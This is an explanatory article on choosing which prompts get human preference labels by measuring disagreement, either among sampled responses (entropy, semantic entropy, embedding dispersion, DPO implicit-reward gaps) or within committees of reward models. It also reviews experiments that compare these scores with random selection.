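# Using disagreement between sampled responses to decide where preference labels are needed

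## Preference labels and the problem of choosing prompts

Developers who train a language model on human preferences show people two of its responses to the same request and ask which is better. Each judgement takes time and money, and developers can usually collect far more requests than people can judge. To ration the judgements, a developer can have the model answer each request several times, measure how much the answers disagree, and send people only the requests on which the answers disagree most. Variants of this method measure disagreement between models instead of between answers. These methods are all forms of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model's current state determines which examples people label next. They all assume that a human judgement would add little where there is agreement, which is hard to check.

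### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model takes text from a user, called a prompt, and produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers call this distribution the policy.

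The sampling temperature controls how much the sampled responses vary. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. They become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so the responses are nearly identical. Any measure of disagreement between responses therefore depends on the temperature, and its values for two prompts are comparable only at the same temperature.

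A preference label is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Labellers often use a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Developers then usually reduce the rating to a single bit, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He adds that the preferred response need not be correct, since both responses may be wrong and one only less bad than the other.

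Preference labels are expensive, and they become less useful as the model changes. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches and much of the early work thrown away. He also reports that labels work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer cannot simply stockpile them.

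To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the labeller prefers A with probability 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

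Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training adjusts it to make the collected labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average loss, where the loss for each label is −log P(preferred response beats the other). In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the label prefers A and 1.31 if it prefers B.

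The slope of that loss explains much of the appeal of choosing labels carefully. If the reward model gives probability p to the label that arrives, the slope with respect to the estimated difference in reward has size 1 − p. A label predicted at 0.993 therefore gives a slope of only 0.007 and barely changes the estimate. If the model's probabilities are right, the average size of the slope, calculated before the label arrives, is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the model considers both labels equally likely and about 0.014 when the estimated rewards differ by 5. But if the model gives 0.993 to the wrong label, the correct label gives a slope of 0.993, and a rule that skips confident cases never collects that label.

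The reward is a simplification. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert points out that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, and that people's preferences drift and depend on how the question is framed. Methods for choosing labels have the same problems, since nearly all of them assume a stable preference to learn.

After training a reward model, the classic procedure uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. It also penalises drift from the starting policy, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. The procedure maximises average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting policy, where the developer sets β.

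Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter method that needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the known form of the best policy for this trade-off, which multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving this formula for r gives a response's reward in terms of how much more probable the response is under the trained policy than under the starting policy, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between responses to one prompt, so this term cancels. The policy can then replace the reward model in the loss, and the developer trains it directly on the labels. The implied reward is also useful for scoring prompts.

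### The active-learning loop

The ordinary way to gather labels is to choose prompts at random, label them all, and train afterwards. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls training on such a fixed collection offline, and contrasts it with the online case, in which the developer can collect further labels as the model changes. Active learning needs the second arrangement. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, set out a version that shows the parts clearly:

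1. Start with a pool of unlabelled prompts and draw a large random set from it.
2. Generate a pair of responses to each prompt with the latest version of the policy.
3. Compute an acquisition score for each prompt and its pair, and rank them. The acquisition score is whatever number stands in for the value of a label.
4. Send the highest-ranked batch to the labellers.
5. Add the new labels to all the earlier ones and retrain.
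6. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

A budget of 2,000 labels in batches of 200 gives ten rounds. Smaller batches allow the scores to be updated more often as the model changes, but require more retraining. In step 5, Muldrew and colleagues return to the original weights every round and train to convergence on all the data labelled so far, which makes sense only if labels cost more than computing. A weekly delivery schedule like the one Lambert describes would in any case limit a developer to a few rounds.

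The loop has to generate a pair of responses for each prompt before it can score them, including for prompts that no labeller will ever see. Active learning for tasks such as image classification doesn't need this step because the images already exist. The extra computation offsets part of the saving from collecting fewer labels.

Experimenters test whether the acquisition score helps by running the same loop with step 3 replaced by a random draw, collecting the same number of labels in both runs. This random control is more informative than a comparison with an untrained model, because training on labels can improve a model even when the score selects prompts no better than chance.

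### Query by committee

Using disagreement as the score predates language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a learner that chooses its own questions. Many models may fit the answers received so far, so the learner draws several of them at random to form a committee and asks about an input on which the committee splits evenly between two answers. Either answer rules out roughly half of the remaining models, whereas an input on which they all agree rules out none.

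The simplest illustration from Seung and colleagues is a guessing game. A teacher holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses numbers and is told whether each is too high or too low. The replies narrow the hidden number to an interval. A guess outside that interval is wasted because the reply would be the same for every remaining candidate, while a guess at the midpoint halves the interval. Ten midpoint guesses leave an interval of width 1/1024, compared with an average of about 1/6 after ten random guesses. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for a simple linear classifier, whose error eventually fell exponentially with the number of questions when a committee chose them, but only as an inverse power when they were random.

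Two findings from this early work carry over to preference labels. First, the committee in the 1992 scheme screens random inputs until it finds a disputed one, and this search takes longer as the models improve, in inverse proportion to their error. Second, a learner that constructs the most informative question each time can stop improving. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes a case with two hidden numbers where each question tests only one of them. Such a learner can keep asking about the first number forever, so its error never falls below a fixed level. Screening questions drawn at random from the real distribution prevents this, because both numbers keep coming up. Someone choosing prompts runs a similar risk if the highest-scoring prompts keep coming from one disputed topic.

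The guarantees do not carry over to preference labels. Freund and colleagues assumed deterministic, noiseless answers, so one reply could eliminate a model for good. Under Bradley-Terry, a labeller prefers the lower-reward response 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, so a single label cannot eliminate a model. Choosing prompts by disagreement is therefore a heuristic here, and experiments are needed to show whether it saves labels on real preferences.

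### Two reasons for being unsure

Noise matters because a model can be unsure for two reasons, and only one of them justifies paying for more labels. That one is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or labels could remove. Suppose a reward model has seen labels only on casual conversation and is given two answers about drug dosages to compare. It may give each an even chance of being the better answer, though any pharmacist would pick the same one. A few hundred labels from pharmacists would settle many such cases.

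Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous prompts or differences between people, so it remains however much the model learns. In his lecture, Lambert puts two poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. If readers split evenly, more labels will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it. In the terms used earlier, these labels look valuable because each has a push of 0.5, but the pushes go in opposite directions and cancel.

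A single reward model that returns 0.5 for both the dosage question and the poems gives no way to tell the two cases apart, but several reward models might. On the dosage question, one could return 0.95 and another 0.05 because nothing in their training has settled the answer, whereas on the poems all of them should settle near 0.5 after enough labels. This is the main reason to use a committee of reward models despite the extra computation.

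The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can fall on either side depending on what the model can represent. For example, if doctors prefer one style of answer and patients another, a reward model given only the text cannot distinguish their disagreement from irreducible noise. If its input also identifies who is judging, it can learn the difference between the two groups.

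### What exactly disagrees

"Disagreement" in this literature refers to at least three quantities, and they measure different things.

Response disagreement is how much several responses sampled from one policy differ in content. Policy divergence is how much two policies, such as the current model and its starting point, differ in the probabilities they assign to the same responses. Committee disagreement is how much several reward models differ about which response is better.

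Response disagreement, policy divergence and disagreement within a committee of reward models can differ on ordinary prompts. If a prompt asks for a name for a grey cat, the samples will vary widely, though the policy may have barely moved from its starting point and the reward models may agree on how to rank any two names. If the starting policy always granted a request and the trained policy always refuses it in the same words, response disagreement is zero but policy divergence is large. If both policies always give the same wrong answer to a factual question, response disagreement and policy divergence are both zero, and the committee has no two distinct responses to compare.

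Only committee disagreement descends directly from the 1992 idea. In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan explain that a single model's uncertainty reflects only that model, while a committee samples the range of models the data still allow. Muldrew and colleagues note that the spread of a language model's outputs does not by itself capture how well the model reflects what labellers prefer. Varied responses may be equally good, and similar ones may all be bad. A result obtained with one of the three measures is therefore weak evidence for the others.

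### Who gives the labels in experiments

In most experiments on these methods, a simulated labeller (a model standing in for a person) compares the responses. Each combination of dataset, model, acquisition score and random seed needs fresh responses and therefore new labels, so Muldrew and colleagues judged human labelling impractical and used OpenAI's GPT-4. Before choosing it, they had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 agreed with itself more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Self-agreement is a weak test of a labeller, but they also cite evidence from Rafailov and colleagues that on summarization GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

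Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) tested *AERO*, a recent committee method, with preference labels from a fixed reward model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair. They acknowledge that this leaves out the variability of human feedback. It probably makes disagreement-based selection look better than it would with human labellers, because every dispute has an answer that labels can reveal, and no labels are wasted on pairs that would divide people. The same reward model also judged their main comparison of trained policies, although they added outside benchmarks with different judges. Savings measured this way are in queries to a model, and the number of human labels saved could be smaller.

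## Scoring prompts by how much the sampled responses differ

Measuring disagreement among the policy's own responses takes the least extra work, because the developer has to generate some of them anyway. The score needs no labels or reward model, only a rule for measuring how much responses differ. The rule can compare final answers, wording, meaning, or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), and the choice changes which prompts score highest.

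### Counting answers

If a response ends in a number or a multiple-choice option, a program can extract the answer and count votes. With k samples, self-consistency is the share that gives the most common answer. The entropy of the votes uses the whole count:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a.

The entropy is 0 when all k samples agree and reaches its maximum, ln k, when no two agree. For ten samples, the maximum is 2.30 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

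An early use of such counts on language models involved no preference labels. In *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a model answer up to 1,000 questions ten times each and picked the four to eight questions whose answers varied most. A person wrote worked solutions to these, which were then added to the model's prompt as examples. The control used randomly chosen questions, annotated in the same way. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, average accuracy over eight reasoning tasks was 71.8% with random questions, 74.9% with questions chosen by the number of distinct answers, and 75.3% with questions chosen by the entropy of the answers. With the stronger code-davinci-002, the figures were 79.4%, 80.9% and 81.6%. Choosing questions by asking the model how confident it was did not work, because the model was overconfident.

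The result only partly applies to preference labels. Diao and colleagues' annotator supplied the right answer and the reasoning, whereas a preference label only records which of two existing responses is better.

Counting distinct answers is also cruder than entropy. Splits of nine to one and five to five both contain two answers, so both score 2/10, but their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69. So many questions tied in one yes-or-no dataset that Diao and colleagues also had to take the frequency of each answer into account.

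Vote counting requires generating k responses per prompt and almost no other computation. Response length hardly matters because the method compares only final answers, but temperature and sample count matter a lot. Suppose a policy answers in one token and is right with probability 0.8 at temperature 1, with a single wrong alternative. Ten samples are unanimous about 11% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to about 55%, although the policy hasn't changed. Five samples at temperature 1 are unanimous 33% of the time.

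### Four prompts

The following example shows what vote entropy rewards. Each prompt gets ten samples, and each poem counts as its own answer.

| Prompt | Ten sampled responses | Share of the most common | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All give the correct answer | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | All give the same wrong answer | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | Ten different, equally good poems | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| D | Five right, five wrong in the same way | 0.5 | 0.69 |

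If a developer can afford only one label, D is the better choice, because the policy already produces the right answer half the time and a label can distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. A developer who followed the disagreement scores would label the poems instead, and if the poems are equally good, that label would record one person's taste. Ranking factual and open-ended prompts separately would keep C from displacing D.

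On prompt B, the model repeats the same wrong answer, so B gets the same score as A. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that selects B also selects A. If B reached a labeller by chance, the labeller would be comparing two copies of one wrong answer and could correct it only by writing a new one. How far the scheme can be trusted depends on how common such prompts are, and a later section reviews the evidence.

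### Predictive entropy from token probabilities

Most responses in preference data have no short answer to extract. Predictive entropy doesn't need one, because it uses the probability that the policy gave to each whole response. It is the average of −ln p(y|x) over responses y to prompt x, where ln p(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. A developer estimates it from a few samples; Muldrew and colleagues used eight. A small sample makes the estimate noisy but not biased. The method requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

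Response length badly distorts the entropy score. If tokens average 0.5 nats each, a 50-token response contributes 25 nats and a 200-token response contributes 100, so prompts that call for long responses rank highest whether or not the policy is unsure about them. The usual remedy is to divide each response's total by its number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and reported that it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. Muldrew and colleagues summed the token log-probabilities without dividing, so their entropy score may partly have measured length.

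The same bias can make a poor score look good. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that many automatic measures of correctness also depend on response length, so a score that tracks length will appear to predict errors. Testing an acquisition score with a judge that favors long responses will probably have a similar effect.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that common software for running models usually returns log-probabilities computed at temperature 1, even when it samples tokens at a different temperature. Averaging those log-probabilities over samples drawn at temperature 0.7 gives the entropy of neither the temperature-0.7 distribution nor the temperature-1 distribution.

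A deeper problem is that the score also depends on wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different token sequences, so a prompt gets a high score if the policy always gives the same answer but varies the phrasing. Prompt A could have a higher predictive entropy than D merely because its correct answer can be phrased in more ways.

Even so, token probabilities do well on short factual answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability of a single response with the average similarity among five as measures of confidence, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, single-response probability scored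 0.841 and sample similarity scored 0.793. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they scored 0.836 and about 0.76. For prompts like these, generating several samples may be a waste of compute.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning instead of wording. In the version tested by Farquhar and colleagues, it takes four steps:

1. Sample ten responses at temperature 1.
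2. Take each response in turn and compare it with the first member of every existing cluster. A second language model judges whether each of the two entails the other, given the question. If both entailments hold, the response joins that cluster; if it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of these cluster probabilities.

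A discrete variant replaces step 3 with the share of samples in each cluster, so it works without token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. For short answers, it amounts to vote entropy with a better way of recognising when two samples give the same answer.

Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised predictive entropy. The answers were sentence-length responses to factual questions and word problems, each with a reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't address consistent errors or separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It therefore doesn't change where the vote count placed B and C.

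The comparisons in step 2 require computation beyond that used for sampling. If all ten responses agree, each response after the first needs one comparison, for a total of nine. If all ten differ, scoring takes 0 + 1 + ... + 9 = 45 comparisons, each with up to two entailment judgements. The highest-ranked prompts therefore take the most computation to score.

Length still affects the clustering even where it no longer affects the probabilities. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples gave the year a service launched and others gave the exact date, and the method treated the model as uncertain. Longer responses contain many more of these differences. For biographies of about 440 characters, Farquhar and colleagues had to split each text into single claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to every question. If the method instead compares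 whole responses, ten sampled paragraphs of advice will rarely entail one another in both directions, so each usually becomes its own cluster and the prompt scores 2.30, the same as the poems.

The number of samples also limits the score, because a meaning that doesn't appear in any sample adds nothing to it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) sampled programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o across 175 programming problems and reports an entropy of 1.22 with five samples and 2.23 with thirty. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, divide the entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples. This puts scores from different sample counts on one scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't recover meanings that the samples missed.

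McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. Suppose ten samples contain four meanings, two of which occur once. The estimated total is 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5 meanings, so one is probably missing. The formula fails when every sample is different, as with the poems, and they then substitute an estimate based on how strongly the responses entail one another. On biomedical questions, the corrected entropy from ten samples had a mean squared error of 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the model, against a reference computed from a hundred samples, compared with 1.64 to 2.04 for the uncorrected entropy. The estimated number of meanings, used alone as a score, also detected wrong answers as well as or better than most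 of the more elaborate methods they tried.

Low temperatures hide disagreement here, as they do in vote counts. In Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers that looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. In one setting in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's performance rose from 0.548 at temperature 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4. Temperature 1 is a sensible default for scoring, even if the pair sent to the labeller is sampled at a lower temperature.

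### Embedding dispersion

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two responses mean the same thing. Embedding dispersion avoids that decision by using an embedding model to turn each response into a vector of length one, then measuring how spread out the vectors are. *Distance Is All You Need* (2025) adds up the vectors' distances from their average. Hobelsberger and colleagues average the cosine similarity over all pairs, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. *Semantic Volume* (2025) favors this family of scores, arguing that semantic entropy ignores differences within a cluster.

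This method requires sampling k responses and running each through a small model once, with no entailment judgements. A graded score is also more useful than ten separate clusters when long responses share most of their content.

Dispersion can mislead because distance between embeddings reflects topic and style as well as truth. If the right and wrong answers to prompt D differed by one digit and their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.95, each of the ten vectors would lie about 0.16 from the average. If the two answers were on unrelated subjects, with a similarity of 0, the distance would be 0.71. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases. Dispersion would thus rank a harmless change of subject far above a wrong dose. Entailment models can catch contradictions that cosine similarity misses, which is why Hobelsberger and colleagues tried both. Temperature still controls how varied the samples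 are. A sum of distances also grows with k, so either every prompt needs the same number of samples or the distances should be averaged.

### Policy divergence and the implicit reward

None of these scores refers to what labellers prefer. DPO provides one that does, at little extra cost. Written as a formula, the reward implied by a DPO policy (its implicit reward) is

r(x, y) = β ln [ p_current(y|x) / p_reference(y|x) ],

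plus the term that cancels between responses to one prompt. The reference is the starting policy.

If two responses have log-ratios of +5 and −3, training has made the first about 148 times more probable and the second about 20 times less probable. With β = 0.2, their implicit rewards are 1.0 and −0.6. The gap is 1.6, and sigmoid(1.6) gives an 83% chance that a labeller prefers the first. The gap measures policy divergence on these two responses, and is large when the current policy and the reference assign them very different relative probabilities.

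Scoring a prompt this way requires sampling two responses and running each once through both policies. Temperature affects which responses the policy samples, but not the log-ratio of a given response, provided that both probabilities are computed at the same temperature. The log-ratio depends on length because it is a sum over tokens, so a shift of 0.025 per token adds up to +5 over 200 tokens. Before any training, the two policies are identical, so every gap is zero and the scores can't guide the first round of selection.

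It is not obvious whether to label pairs with large gaps or small ones. By the slope argument in the previous section, a pair with no gap gives a slope of 0.5 whichever way the label goes. A pair with a gap of 1.6 gives 0.83 if the label contradicts the policy and 0.17 if it agrees, so the average exceeds 0.5 only if the policy is wrong about such pairs more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues nevertheless chose the largest gaps, reasoning that early in training the policy is often confidently wrong and that those errors are the ones worth correcting.

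Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, made the opposite choice for pairs that already had labels. They subtracted the rejected response's implicit reward from the preferred one's and kept the pairs with the smallest results, including negative ones, where the policy has the order wrong. Training on the roughly 10% of the data selected this way beat training on all of it in more than two thirds of their comparisons. The sign of the gap depends on the label, so their method reduces training but not labelling. Before labelling, a large gap may mean that the policy is confidently right or wrong.

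### Active Preference Learning

Muldrew and colleagues tested both kinds of score on two tasks in 2024, using the loop described earlier. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model continued IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts from the TLDR dataset. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 4,000 review prompts or 2,048 Reddit posts at temperature 0.7, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs with the highest scores.

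They compared four rules: random choice, predictive entropy, the implicit-reward gap, and a combination that shortlisted prompts by entropy from a larger pool and then ranked the pairs by gap. They ran each rule with nine random seeds. GPT-4 also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts, comparing the trained policy's reviews with the starting policy's and its summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won, with standard errors.

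| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Reward gap | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 67 ± 1.2 | 68 ± 1.1 | 68 ± 0.3 | 68 ± 0.4 |
| IMDB | 256 | 76 ± 0.8 | 74 ± 0.9 | 82 ± 0.5 | 81 ± 0.7 |
| IMDB | 512 | 84 ± 0.4 | 84 ± 0.9 | 87 ± 0.7 | 89 ± 0.6 |
| IMDB | 768 | 88 ± 0.4 | 89 ± 0.4 | 90 ± 0.4 | 92 ± 0.5 |
| TLDR | 128 | 51 ± 0.8 | 51 ± 1.3 | 52 ± 1.2 | 53 ± 0.6 |
| TLDR | 256 | 55 ± 1.0 | 57 ± 1.0 | 56 ± 1.2 | 55 ± 1.0 |
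| TLDR | 384 | 55 ± 0.9 | 56 ± 1.7 | 58 ± 1.0 | 59 ± 0.7 |
| TLDR | 512 | 56 ± 1.2 | 58 ± 1.0 | 60 ± 0.9 | 59 ± 1.0 |

Entropy alone scored between two points below random selection and two points above, so it gave no reliable gain. The reward gap beat random selection at every size, by one to six points, though the differences at 128 labels are within the noise, as expected when the first round is blind. Comparing sizes in the table shows that the gap saved roughly a quarter to a third of the labels. On IMDB reviews, 512 labels chosen by gap did nearly as well as 768 random ones (87% against 88%), and on TLDR summaries, 384 did slightly better than 512 random ones. Adding entropy helped at the larger sizes on IMDB but not consistently on TLDR, so Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the gap by itself.

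When they checked the selected pairs, they found that the gap rule had picked many on which the policy was confidently wrong, while random choice gave a fairly even spread. That fits their explanation, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from another possibility, which is that responses with very different implicit rewards are easier to tell apart and so get cleaner labels.

A later paper, *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), ran the four rules on reasoning problems as baselines for its own method, with similar results. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.6% after four rounds with random selection, 36.6% with entropy, 37.3% with the gap and 39.4% with both. On the harder MATH benchmark, random selection was slightly ahead of the other three after the first round. Because these problems have right answers, disputed samples are often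 cases like D and seldom cases like C, which favours selection by disagreement.

### The retest on newer models

Oh, Lee and colleagues repeated the test in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, and the labels came from three reward models of differing quality and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. They first trained each policy to imitate good responses, then ran 625 steps of DPO on fresh pairs, with three seeds per setting. The active rule was the combination of entropy and reward gap. Besides the win rate against the starting policy, they tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to catch policies that scored well with the judge but got worse at other tasks.

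Active selection showed no consistent gain over random selection. The reported results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. These included all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, sometimes by a wide margin. On harmlessness prompts judged by GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons after random selection and 66% after active selection. On instruction-following prompts judged by the full GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% with random pairs and 49% with active ones, which was slightly worse than not training at all.

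Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, against 9 for random selection, or about 20 times as long. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost 19 cents, which is little compared with the cost of a careful human comparison. Saving even a few labels per cycle would cover it. The stronger objection to active selection is that Oh and colleagues found no such saving.

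Active selection seemed to protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, on harmlessness prompts. With random selection, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under one reward model and 12.4 under another. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The losses came from occasional runs that collapsed. In one example, the policy's responses shrank from 206 characters to nothing by step 500, while the reward model still scored it above 70% against the starting policy.

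The protection wasn't general. On the instruction-following prompts, active selection lost more than nine points on average in three settings, and random selection gained in one of those. Across all 27 settings, random selection had six losses of this size and active selection had three. Three seeds are too few to draw much from this difference, because if one of the six runs in a setting collapses, it will be a random-selection run half the time by chance. A developer worried about collapse would do better to watch benchmark accuracy and response length during training than to rely on the acquisition score.

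Several differences from the 2024 experiments could explain the change in result. Oh and colleagues suggest that newer models need so little steering that almost any pair of their responses is informative. Their runs were also much longer. Muldrew and colleagues' advantage on reviews had already shrunk from six points at 256 labels to two at 768, so a comparison of finished models could miss an early saving. Oh and colleagues also tested only the combined rule, not the reward gap alone that Muldrew and colleagues had recommended, and their entropy stage has the same weakness for long responses. They note that they did not test models above 7 billion parameters, rules that seek varied prompts, or tasks such as coding or long reasoning. The retest shows that the combined rule cannot be assumed to work on current models. It does not settle whether other rules would work, including those that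 replace the single implicit reward with a committee of reward models.

### Running a fair random control

Because the results are so mixed, a developer has to run the comparison on their own prompts, and it is easy to get wrong. The active and control arms should differ only in how they select what to label, with the same pool, starting policy, temperature, labellers, number of labels and amount of training. Forming the pairs needs particular care, because if the active arm generates ten responses per prompt and labels the two that contrast most, while the control labels the first two it draws, any difference in results may come from the choice of pair. Oh and colleagues avoided this by having the control choose at random from the same candidate pairs.

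Even with the same number of labels, the active arm uses more computation than the control. If it scores 20,000 prompts with ten samples each in order to label 2,000 of them, it needs 200,000 responses, while the control needs 4,000. At a fifth of a cent per response, the difference is about $390, which could have bought the control about 195 more labels at $2 each. A second control with labels on 2,195 randomly chosen prompts would show whether scoring was the better use of the money. This correction matters less when labels cost more relative to responses.

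A third control should use some easily computed property of the prompt, because a random control cannot show why a score works. Pishehvar and colleagues found this when choosing which questions a small model should pass to a large one. On synthetic arithmetic, semantic entropy performed very well, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations worked just as well and required no model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat a difficulty measure based on the number of reasoning steps, and it improved accuracy by up to nine points over random choice at equal cost. For preference labels, the obvious properties to try are expected response length and topic. If choosing the prompts with the longest expected responses works as well as predictive entropy, there is no need to sample responses.

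The number of runs determines how small a saving the test can detect. With nine seeds, Muldrew and colleagues' standard errors on summaries were about one point. Three seeds with the same spread would give a standard error of 1.7 points per arm and about 2.4 for the difference between arms, so a real gain of two or three points would be indistinguishable from noise. Each arm should draw a fresh random subset for every seed, and the developer should report both individual runs and averages, since one collapsed run out of three can dominate the average.

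The test prompts should be a random sample of the prompts the model will face, including those the rule would skip. Testing only on prompts whose responses disagree would favour the active arm and hide any damage elsewhere. A judge other than the one that supplied the labels should score the results, ideally with people checking a sample. The developer should evaluate both arms with several different numbers of labels, because the useful result is how many labels on random prompts it takes to match a given number on selected prompts, and that ratio can change as training goes on.

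## Scoring prompts by how much reward models disagree

If ten sampled poems all differ, response disagreement is at its maximum, even if no reader would prefer one to another. A committee of reward models can avoid this mistake because each model predicts which of two responses is better, which is what a preference label records. Committee disagreement is therefore a more relevant score, but it takes more work to set up, because the developer needs several reward models and enough labels to train them before the first round of selection.

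### Three formulas and three committees

Take a prompt, two responses A and B, and a committee of K reward models. Member k gives a probability p_k that a labeller prefers A, calculated from the difference between its two rewards. Write p̄ for the average of these probabilities. The simplest score is their variance:

V = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

Vote entropy uses only each member's favourite response. If a share v_j of the members gives its highest reward to response j, then

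VE = −Σ v_j ln v_j

This formula also works with more than two responses. Singhal and colleagues have each member vote among 20 responses to a prompt.

Mutual information needs the entropy of a single yes-or-no prediction, H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and 0.693 when p is 0.5. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

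MI = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The first term is the committee's total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if one member turned out to be right, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them estimates epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) picks the candidates with the largest difference.

Three five-member committees show what the subtraction does.

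| Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.396 | 0.162 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |

When all five members give 0.5, they agree that the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. Two equally good poems should produce this result, so the prompt that ranked first by response disagreement falls to the bottom. The divided committee also averages 0.5 but scores about 0.40 nats.

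That number is the amount by which one label would reduce uncertainty about which of the five members is the right model of the labeller. Suppose each is equally likely to be right beforehand. If the label favours A, Bayes' rule raises the combined probability of the two members at 0.95 from 40% to 76%, and lowers that of the two at 0.05 from 40% to 4%. The entropy over the five members falls from 1.61 to 1.21 nats, a drop of 0.40. A label for B swaps the two pairs' probabilities and lowers the entropy by the same amount.

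When all five members give 0.95, the disagreement score is again zero, whether or not they are right. If they all learned from labels that favoured long responses, they may all give 0.95 to a long wrong answer, and a rule that skips prompts with low disagreement scores would leave the mistake uncorrected.

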